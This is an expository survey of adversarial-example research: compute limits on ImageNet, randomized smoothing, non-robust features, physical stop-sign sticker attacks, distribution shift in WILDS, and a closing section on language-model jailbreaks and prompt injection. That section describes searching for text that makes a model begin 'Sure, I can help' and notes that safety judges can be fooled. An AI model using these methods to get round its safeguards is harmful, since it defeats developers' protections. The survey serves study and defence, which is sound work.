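One training pass over ImageNet involves about 1,250 times as many pixel values as one over CIFAR-10, and adversarial training multiplies the computation further. Researchers therefore cut computation on ImageNet. Jung and Szyller trained with ten attack steps per picture on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. Wang fine-tuned on ten ImageNet pictures per class, less than 1% of the training set, because attacking every picture would have taken too much computation.

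Testing on ImageNet also takes a lot of compute, so papers usually test on a small sample. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports robust accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which leaves a margin of error of about three percentage points. Even the usual 5,000 pictures include only five per class. Researchers found that deer were especially easy to attack on CIFAR-10, but five pictures are far too few to reveal a similar weakness in an ImageNet class.

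The most robust networks listed in *VanillaBench* keep 75.28% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. This 13-point gap does not measure how much harder ImageNet is, because the ImageNet attacker can change each pixel value by only half as much. Halving that limit on CIFAR-10 raised the score of Hou and Liu's network by more than 20 points.

Other differences make robustness harder to achieve on ImageNet. The attacker can change 49 times as many values, so the total change can be 3.5 times as large in Euclidean length, even with half the budget per value. ImageNet also has more than a hundred dog breeds, and an attack succeeds even if it only makes the network mistake one terrier breed for another. CIFAR-100 gives a rough idea of how much the classes matter, since its pictures have the same size and budget as CIFAR-10's. The networks in *VanillaBench* average 53.4% robust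 accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32.1% on CIFAR-100, though CIFAR-100 also has a tenth as many training pictures per class.

### Adversarial training on large pictures

Adversarial training also works on ImageNet. The 30 ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* average 46.7% robust accuracy, while ordinary networks score close to zero under adversarial attack. The average clean accuracy of the *VanillaBench* networks rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

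Training attacks on ImageNet often use fewer steps than those on CIFAR-10. The four main networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* were trained on three-step attacks. A short attack isn't necessarily weak at the smaller perturbation budget, since Jung and Szyller's five steps of 1/255 can cover the full 4/255.

On the small sets, networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel often failed when an attacker changed a few pixels completely, and this weakness carried over to ImageNet. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports an ImageNet attack limited to 50 of a picture's 50,176 pixels. The attack left an ordinary ResNet-50 with about 4% accuracy and two adversarially trained ones with about 9% and 10%. A robust transformer kept about 28%, so the weakness varies in severity between networks.

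### Randomised smoothing

On MNIST, methods that prove a network's robustness require a small network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided this restriction in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* by basing their proof on a classifier's predictions on noisy images instead of its weights.

Their method starts with any base classifier $f$ and builds a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. To classify a picture, $g$ makes many copies, adds separate random noise of size $\sigma$ to each, and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often:

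$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose $f$ gives the most common class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Then no change to the picture with a Euclidean length below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the answer of $g$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, the function that straightened the lines for CIFAR-10.1.

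The guarantee works because an attacker who adds $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, and $f$ must give mostly the same answers on both. Cohen's group proved that the worst possible $f$ is a linear classifier whose border lies at right angles to the shift. Its probability for the top class falls to

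$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

With two classes, the prediction stays the same as long as its probability under the noise exceeds one half, which is guaranteed when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This is provably the largest radius that can be guaranteed from these probabilities alone.

In practice, the program has to estimate $p_A$ from a sample. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $f$ classifies 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as "cat", then $p_A$ is at least about 0.897 with 99.9% confidence. The program assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class, so $p_B$ is 0.103. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.897) \approx 1.265$, the certified radius is $0.5 \times 1.265 \approx 0.63$.

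On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported these results, where certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the one stated:

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The third row seems to contain an error. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the program can certify a radius of at most about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 at $\sigma = 0.5$. The 19% probably belongs to $\sigma = 1$.

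These radii are small compared with the changes allowed in the usual ImageNet attack. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over 150,528 values, moves each value by a third of one brightness step. Covering every change allowed at 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table. The 49% certified accuracy and the 62% accuracy under AutoAttack therefore measure robustness to different sets of changes, and only the certified figure is a guarantee.

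On CIFAR-10, smoothing also outperformed the strongest earlier certification method. It certified more images at every radius with a 110-layer base network, and at all but the smallest radii with the same small network the earlier method used. However, each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, while the earlier proofs are certain.

Larger pictures tolerate more noise, which allows the method a larger radius. Averaging a picture 224 pixels wide down to 32 combines blocks of 49 pixels and divides the noise by seven, so people and networks can recognise a large picture under noise that would make a tiny one unrecognisable. But the large picture also needs a larger radius for the same protection per pixel, so much of this gain only offsets the picture's larger size.

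The main obstacle on ImageNet is time. Certifying one picture took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The group certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures but only 500 from ImageNet, since the full 50,000 would have taken about two months on one graphics card. Classifying an ImageNet picture without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, although the classifier returned no answer for 12% of the pictures.

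### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, measures this drop for 186 robust networks in four tracks. It compares each network with the best ordinary network and with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. The last column includes only comparisons between networks of the same design.

| Track | Robust networks | Average clean accuracy | Behind the best ordinary network | Behind a similar design | Behind the same design |
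|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 points | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 points | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 points | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing robust networks with CoCa, the best ordinary network, exaggerates how much accuracy robustness sacrifices on ImageNet. CoCa scores 91.0% after training on an enormous collection of web pictures and captions, while 29 of the 30 robust networks used no extra data. *VanillaBench* also lists 91.0% as the best result without extra data, so the labels it used to identify extra training data evidently missed CoCa's.

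Comparing networks of the same design is fairer, and robust networks are then about eight percentage points less accurate on clean pictures than standard ones, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. By this measure the finding carried over closely, although the ImageNet networks had to resist only half as much change to each pixel value. The relative increase in errors is smaller on ImageNet. Robust networks make about two and a half times as many mistakes on clean CIFAR-10 pictures as standard networks of similar design, and about one and a half times as many on ImageNet.

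Even this comparison may understate the loss. For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* took the ordinary networks' scores from their original training recipes, although better recipes exist for the same designs. That could explain why one robust ImageNet network scores 0.39 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. On the CIFAR sets, many of the largest robust designs have no published score for an ordinary version, so the comparison uses a smaller related design instead.

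The drop in accuracy is largest on CIFAR-100, even though its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's. Having more classes and fewer examples of each is a more likely cause than image size. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 but also more than twice as many training images per class, and its drop is much smaller.

### Wide residual networks and transformers

For years, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks were wide residual networks, a type of convolutional network with many filters in each layer. On ImageNet, vision transformers became the most robust. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. A convolutional network is built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, so it needs fewer training pictures.

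Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, attributed the difference to the amount of data. They trained transformers adversarially on CIFAR-10 together with 50 million synthetic pictures from a diffusion model. As the share of synthetic pictures in training rose, so did accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

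| Share of synthetic pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| all | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Under AutoAttack, a medium-sized transformer scored 71.31%, compared with 70.69% for a wide residual network with three times as many parameters. A larger transformer, trained five times as long, reached 74.97%.

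The transformer's performance depends heavily on data, but also on how it is trained. It reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with the optimiser normally used for wide residual networks, against 94.4% with a different one, so some earlier transformers may have failed because of their training settings. The comparison also gave the longest training only to the transformers. With training of equal length, their lead was 0.6 points.

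Wu and colleagues measured their progress against an older record of 71.07%, but Bartoldson's group had already reached 73.71% in 2024 with a wide residual network. The top network on *VanillaBench*, at 75.28%, is also a wide residual network. With enough synthetic images, the two types of network score about the same on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet results don't fully fit the contrast either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* examined the 24 highest-ranked robust ImageNet networks and found that seven were versions or close relatives of just two designs, Swin and ConvNeXt. Swin is a transformer, but ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, so part of the apparent difference between the two datasets comes from newer designs outperforming an older one.

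### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation of adversarial examples that should apply to any image dataset. They argued that images contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. An ordinary network uses these patterns because nothing in its training discourages it, and an attacker can then change them without changing what people see.

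They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

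Suppose a feature equals +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a small change to the picture can always flip the feature, its usefulness under attack is −1, so the feature is useful but not robust.

The group tested the idea by building new training sets from CIFAR-10:

1. **A robust set.** They took an adversarially trained network and the values $g(x)$ in its last hidden layer for a training picture $x$. Starting from an unrelated picture, they adjusted the pixels until the network's values matched $g(x)$, and gave the result the label of $x$. The new picture should then contain only the useful features that the robust network relies on. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness.
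2. **A control set.** They repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. Training on this set gave good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.
3. **A set that looks mislabelled.** They altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network gave it another class, and used that class as the label. A picture of a dog might now carry the label "cat" while still looking like a dog. A new network trained on these pictures nevertheless did well on normal, correctly labelled test pictures.

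In the third experiment, a new network learned something about real cats from the attacks. It could not have done so if the attacks had only exploited random faults in one network.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10. They made two versions of the mislabelled set, one with random labels and one in which each class received the label of the next class on the list.

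| Training | Clean accuracy | At 3/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Original set, adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Robust set, ordinary | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Control set, ordinary | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Mislabelled set, random labels | 62.0% | – | – |
| Mislabelled set, next class's label | 33.4% | – | – |

The robust accuracies are higher than AutoAttack would give, because each attack aimed at a single wrong class.

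The replication confirms the central finding. In the last row, a network that learned only what people can see would label every dog as the next class and score 0%. But the robust set protects only against small changes, and almost none of its benefit remains at the standard budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had already questioned the theory and, according to Crawford and colleagues, cited this gap as a sign that robust features alone aren't enough.

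Crawford's group explains the gap differently and qualifies the theory. Some adversarial examples, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit blind spots of one particular network. To find these bugs, the group trained four more networks from different random starts. If an altered picture fools the attacked network but hardly changes the others' answers, it probably uses no feature that the networks share.

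By this measure, bugs made up about 64% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 1/255, but only 0.2% at 8/255. Larger budgets let the attacker change features that all the networks use. When the group built training sets from bugs, new networks scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Bugs are also fragile, with about 86% going back to their original label after a random flip, crop, rotation or colour change, compared with 4.5% of ordinary attacks.

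Bugs can't explain the weakness of the robust set, because they made up less than 10% of successful attacks on that network at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features survived in the robust set and that the new network relearned them.

It is less certain how far all this applies to ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues also report results for Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version with a few broad classes, but the replication covered only CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Attacks built on one network and used on another provide indirect evidence. If networks learn similar features, such attacks should succeed, and they should work best between networks trained in similar ways.

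Fenaux and colleagues tested nine attacks and 181 networks, and found on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that attacks worked better when built on the same kind of network as the target, ordinary or robust. Against ordinary networks, attacks built on other ordinary networks lowered accuracy by 49 points more on CIFAR-10, and 25 points more on ImageNet, than those built on the best robust source. Against robust networks, attacks built on robust ones worked better by at least 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet. This second effect is small on ImageNet, and the smaller attack budget there may account for some of the difference between the datasets.

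### Robust networks as starting points

If adversarial training makes a network rely on features closer to those people use, the network might be a better starting point for other tasks, even without an attacker. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They adapted ImageNet networks to smaller classification tasks, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The robust networks were often more accurate on the new task than ordinary ones, despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet.

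The best level of robustness for the starting network depended on the new dataset. The CIFAR datasets did best with networks trained against much larger adversarial perturbations than most of the other tasks needed. Shrinking the other datasets' images to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarging them again made those tasks behave more like CIFAR. Tiny images have little fine detail, so a network that ignores fine detail loses less accuracy on them. Someone who tested this kind of transfer only on CIFAR-10 would therefore choose a network too robust for ordinary photographs.

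### Settings that did not carry over

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers by rewarding them for guessing the right class, with half of the guesses during training made at random. On CIFAR-10, this raised a small network's accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%. The advantage almost disappeared under AutoAttack's component attacks, so most of the gain came from gradient masking, as Zou's group acknowledged.

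Combining rewards with adversarial training gave more convincing results. On CIFAR-10, the combined method scored between 32% and 36% under AutoAttack's component attacks, while adversarial training alone scored between 20% and 25%. The combined method's clean accuracy was about three points lower than that of ordinary training.

The group then used the same training settings on ImageNet-100, which consists of 100 ImageNet classes, at 224 by 224 pixels. Clean accuracy fell from 57.6% with ordinary training to 45.9% with the combined method. The combined method's accuracy under PGD was 18.2%, barely above the 18.0% for rewards without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the combined method's lead over adversarial training without rewards shrank to between one and two points. With ResNet-18, a larger network, adding adversarial training to rewards lowered clean accuracy from 73.9% to 65.3%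 and accuracy under PGD from 49.0% to 43.0%.

Zou and colleagues suggest that settings designed for CIFAR need retuning for larger and more complex images. Their PGD test shows how much a setting's effect can depend on image size. They allowed changes of Euclidean length 7 on both datasets. Spread evenly, that is about 32 brightness steps per value in a CIFAR image but fewer than five in a 224-pixel image.

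Settings tuned on ImageNet don't necessarily help on CIFAR-10. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tried nine combinations of settings for its few-pixel attack on ImageNet. The best combination made the attack 3.2 points stronger against one network and 1.8 points stronger against another, but it made no significant difference in any of 13 tests on CIFAR-10.

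## From benchmark pictures to deployed systems and language models

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both consist mainly of web photographs that researchers gathered to compare methods. A finding that holds on both may still fail in a hospital or a car. Critics of small-image benchmarks give three reasons to expect this. The pictures are tiny and show one object near the centre, unlike most images from cameras in practical use. The classes are arbitrary, since few applications need to distinguish frogs from trucks. And the standard robustness test allows only changes too small to notice, while a real attacker could make larger ones.

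### What an attacker may change

The rule about small changes has drawn the most detailed criticism. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real situations in which an attacker would have to follow it. They sorted attackers by what they can submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| a given picture, with changes nobody can detect | none found |
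| a given picture, with any changes that preserve its content | a pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
| anything that looks genuine to people | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| anything that carries a certain content | spam, or malware that still runs |
| anything at all | a thief unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate's viewers will tolerate cropping or a wide border, so the changes can be obvious. An attacker may sometimes prefer a change that is hard to see, for instance to avoid blame, but the group found no case that required one.

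"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" examines the attacks that other papers use as motivation. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Altering a licence plate so that a camera misreads it may only prompt a person to check the image, so covering the plate with mud would work better. Even when an attacker does want an invisible change, a limit on how much each pixel value can change is a poor guide to what people notice, since it rules out shifting a picture sideways by one pixel.

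In the simplest attack on their list, the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Adversarial training makes this attack easier because it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group mislabels 12.7% of clean pictures, so an attacker would need about 8 tries on average. Its ordinarily trained counterpart mislabels 4.8%, so the same attack would take about 21.

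Goodfellow, who had helped to introduce the FGSM attack and was a member of Gilmer's group, disagreed with the others on this point. He argued that security depends less on how many errors exist than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should estimate how often they will face an attacker. If a share $p$ of all inputs comes from attackers who stay within the budget, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall when

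$$p \times (\text{accuracy gained under attack}) > (1-p) \times (\text{clean accuracy lost})$$

For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the gain is about 45.8 points and the loss 7.9, so adversarial training raises overall accuracy if attackers supply more than about 15% of the pictures. For a different pair of networks, the paper gives a break-even point of 7.1%. Either share would be high for most photo services but perhaps not for a spam filter. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally serious, which is rarely true.

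To see how far robustness to small changes extends, the group attacked the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained for a budget of 0.3, allowing any change that left the digit readable. When they altered only background pixels more than two steps away from the pen stroke, the network got every digit wrong. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also worked, after a median of six tries and without access to the network's weights. This doesn't refute the original result, which concerned only small changes, but the network's 89% is almost no guide to how it handles larger changes that leave the digit readable.

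### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry looked for evidence of what attackers do. They found no adversarial examples among the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training set. They examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

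The sample includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker had used gradients to make the detector accept a page with high confidence, that page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't prove real attackers never compute gradients.

Their stronger argument is about the system around a model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the early ones block bulk activity such as repeated queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer may never learn which layer caught the message. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, makes up to 5,000 queries per image and would probably fail against such a system.

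The number of queries can also be a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found that 88 of the 1,549 papers at the main security conferences from 2019 to 2021 were about attacks against machine learning, and only three of the 88 gave any cost in dollars.

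Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise note that researchers often study a model alone, although in practice it is part of a larger system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the objection to programs that detect intruders on a computer network. Outsiders can't see such a program's gradients or query it freely, and they can't change one property of network traffic without affecting others.

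Gradient attacks can still be useful as tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who follows the same strategy as a gradient attack but tries random changes and keeps the best one. This attacker needs more tries but may end up with much the same altered file, so a gradient attack is a quick way for the defender to find out what the attacker could achieve with enough tries. The more serious problem is that crude attacks are, according to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), more probable than subtle ones and just as hard to defend against.

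### Stickers on a stop sign

Road signs are the best-known test of attacks in the physical world. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues tried to make a classifier read a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". They couldn't alter the background behind the sign, and a camera might not pick up a change of a few brightness steps, so they designed visible black and white stickers that look like graffiti.

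1. They photographed stop signs from various distances and angles and in different light, and added variety by cropping the pictures and changing their brightness.
2. They computed a change to the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrated it in a few places. This showed where the classifier was most sensitive.
3. They restricted the change to sticker-shaped areas in those places and computed it again.
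4. They printed the result, cut it out and stuck it on the sign.

The third step minimises

$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\| + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[J\big(f(x + T(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)\Big]$$

where $M$ is zero outside the stickers, $T$ tilts and scales the stickers to match each photograph $x$, and $J$ is the loss for the label the attacker wants, $y^*$. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. Averaging over many photographs is the main difference from PGD, which needs to fool the network on only one fixed picture.

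The classifier labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45" in all the stationary tests, at distances from 5 to 40 feet. The group then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour while filming with a phone, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. The classifier recognised an unaltered sign every time.

The experiment allowed visible changes but kept other features of the small-image tests. The group had built the classifier, which covered 17 kinds of sign, and knew all its weights. They also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With a less careful, partly random crop, the share of pictures classified as "Speed Limit 45" fell to 70%, although 90% were still mislabeled.

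A car has to find a sign with an object detector before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) raised this objection using data that the sticker group had shared, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* repeated it two years later. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method fooled a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then reported the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs under real driving conditions.

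*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025, gave a clearer picture of how common such weaknesses are. The researchers tested published sticker attacks, including the 2017 one, on four car models from best-selling brands. They tried to hide stop signs and 25-mph signs, using attacks built on public models because the cars' software is secret. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But an attack could succeed every time against one function of certain cars, even where the original paper had reported a success rate below 20% for a similar transfer between models. Results on research models could therefore either overstate or understate an attack's success on commercial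 cars.

Part of the explanation is that the cars remember. Once the system has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. Eykholt's group had expected a car to take a majority vote over many frames, in which case fooling 85% of them would be plenty. With a memory, one correct detection is enough to defeat an attempt to hide the sign. Suppose the system has 20 independent chances to detect a sign and the stickers hide it with probability 0.9 each time. The attack then succeeds with probability

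$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$$

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there. A fake sign with only a 10% chance of being detected in each of 20 frames gets into memory with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the chances aren't really independent and the true figures would be less extreme. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of published hiding attacks with the memory included, some fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker who knew the model completely.

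### New hospitals and new cameras

Testing the objections about pictures and classes does not require an attacker. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data as they would in deployment.

In one of them, a model must decide whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer. Each patch measures 96 by 96 pixels, but as Miller and colleagues explain, the label depends only on the central 32 by 32, the size of an image in the Tiny Images collection. The model was trained on 302,436 patches from three hospitals. Its accuracy was 93.2% on other patches from those hospitals but 70.3% on patches from a new hospital, where guessing would give 50%. Differences in how laboratories stain their tissue are probably the main cause of the drop.

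The 23-point gap probably overstates the effect of changing hospitals. The familiar test patches came from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the model had already seen tissue from the same patients. The results also varied by five or six points between training runs. Still, a hospital that bought such a model expecting 93% accuracy would be badly misled.

Performance dropped similarly on pictures from wildlife cameras. The dataset covers 182 animal species and 323 cameras, which differ in angle, lighting and vegetation. The macro F1 score, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones, fell from 47.0 for familiar cameras to 31.0 for new ones.

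Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed for such shifts. On the hospital slides, all three did worse than ordinary training to varying degrees, with accuracies between 59.5% and 68.4%. On the wildlife cameras, the best of the three beat ordinary training by less than two points.

Results on CIFAR-10.1 would not have led anyone to expect this, since a network's usual test score predicts its accuracy there far better than it does at a new hospital. But the WILDS datasets are not a representative sample of real applications, because the group chose them for their drops in accuracy. It left out several real shifts that had little effect, including one between locations in driving videos. WILDS therefore shows that large drops occur in practice, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

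### Does a better benchmark score help elsewhere?

Developers usually take a network that did well on ImageNet and train it further on their own pictures before deploying it. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested whether a better ImageNet network is also a better starting point. They used 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, and six datasets collected to solve practical problems. For the networks above 70%, they fitted a line to the results. Its slope is the number of points gained on the practical task for each point gained on ImageNet.

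| Task | Slope |
|---|---|
| locating proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| naming animals in wildlife-camera pictures | 0.11 |
| detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| classifying land use from satellites | 0.00 |

At a slope of 0.02, a network that is ten points better on ImageNet gains a fifth of a point on cassava leaves. Networks below 70% on ImageNet did noticeably worse on the practical tasks, so the early progress on ImageNet did carry over, while the later progress mostly didn't.

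A flat line can also mean that a task has no room left for improvement. That is probably true of the satellite pictures, where nearly every network scored above 98.5%, but it isn't true of eye disease. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades, the group's best submissions reached 0.896, while a competitor reached 0.927 with a single network of one of the same designs by training it differently. More varied changes to the training pictures alone raised the score by about 0.03. Changing the training therefore offered a larger gain than switching to a newer network design.

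Fang and colleagues repeated the test with CIFAR-10 as the target, and networks that did better on ImageNet clearly did better on CIFAR-10 too, so the small number of classes can't explain the flat lines. They suspect the origin of the pictures matters more, since CIFAR-10 and the other datasets where earlier work had found good transfer all came from the web. If they are right, agreement between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is weaker evidence of a general finding than it seems, because the two sets have so much in common.

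The study measured ordinary accuracy, so it supports the case against robustness benchmarks only by analogy. Its results also give some hope for better benchmarks. On five of the six tasks, a network's ImageNet score and its average score on the other practical tasks together predicted its result better than the ImageNet score alone.

### The case for a small, exact problem

People who defend the standard attack test mostly accept that it is unrealistic. Their main argument is that withstanding tiny changes is necessary for withstanding realistic ones. Let $S$ be the changes within the budget and $T$ the larger set of changes that leave a picture's content intact. Since $T$ includes everything in $S$,

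$$\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in T} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

and a classifier that fails against $S$ also fails against $T$. This is sound for a classifier that has to cope alone with every change in $T$. It is less convincing for a whole system, since a car with a memory or a spam filter with four layers may be safe enough even though the classifier inside it isn't. Nor does progress on $S$ have to bring progress on $T$, as the MNIST digits with altered backgrounds showed.

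The other argument is that a computer can score millions of attacks without human judges, because a picture within 8/255 of a photograph of a cat is almost always still a picture of a cat. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy chose the problem in 2014 partly for this reason, and hoped that solving this toy problem would help with others. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, judged that this had not happened, because the best defences were trained directly on the measure and did not hold up under other threat models. They recommended starting from attacks that already exist. Their example was a spam filter that other researchers had designed to catch deliberately misspelt words. The filter could not stop every spammer, but it stopped a trick that spammers were using at the time.

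I find the argument from measurement the stronger of the two. The exact rules allowed outsiders to show that so many defences had failed. If the test had been vaguer, the defences' designers could have disputed those findings.

### Language models without a budget or a label

Research on attacks has since moved largely to language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the model will read while doing a task for someone else.

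In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that this research is making no progress. They point out that ten years of work did not solve even the toy problem of small pixel changes, and consider the new problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their group includes Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the image defences.

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, but an attack on a language model succeeds if the answer is harmful, which has no formal definition. Researchers therefore often ask another language model to judge, though even people may be unable to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool judges too. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score even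 though both miss the same harmful answers. Researchers also need to measure usefulness, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, and usefulness is no easier to measure than harm.

Language models also have no counterpart to the 8/255 limit on pixel changes. That limit made sense for images because the correct answer depended on the original picture, and turning a cat into a dog would not be an interesting attack. A developer wants a language model never to explain how to make a bomb, whatever the prompt, so any text is a possible attack. Some researchers even let the attacker retrain the model. This would be pointless against an image classifier, because anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it. But retraining a language model can still help an attacker who only wants dangerous information and doesn't care if the model's other abilities suffer.

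PGD relies on changing pixel values gradually, which isn't possible with words. Attackers have instead searched for a string of text that makes the model begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I can help". Rando and colleagues describe this search as very inefficient and report that people still find better attacks than programs do. Their evidence for that comparison is from 2024, and programs may well have caught up since.

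Other questions are also harder to study without a small, repeatable experiment. To test whether an attacker can tell that a certain picture was in a CIFAR-10 network's training set, a researcher can retrain the network without that picture and compare the results. A single training run of a large language model can cost millions of dollars, and copies or summaries of the same text may appear throughout the training data.

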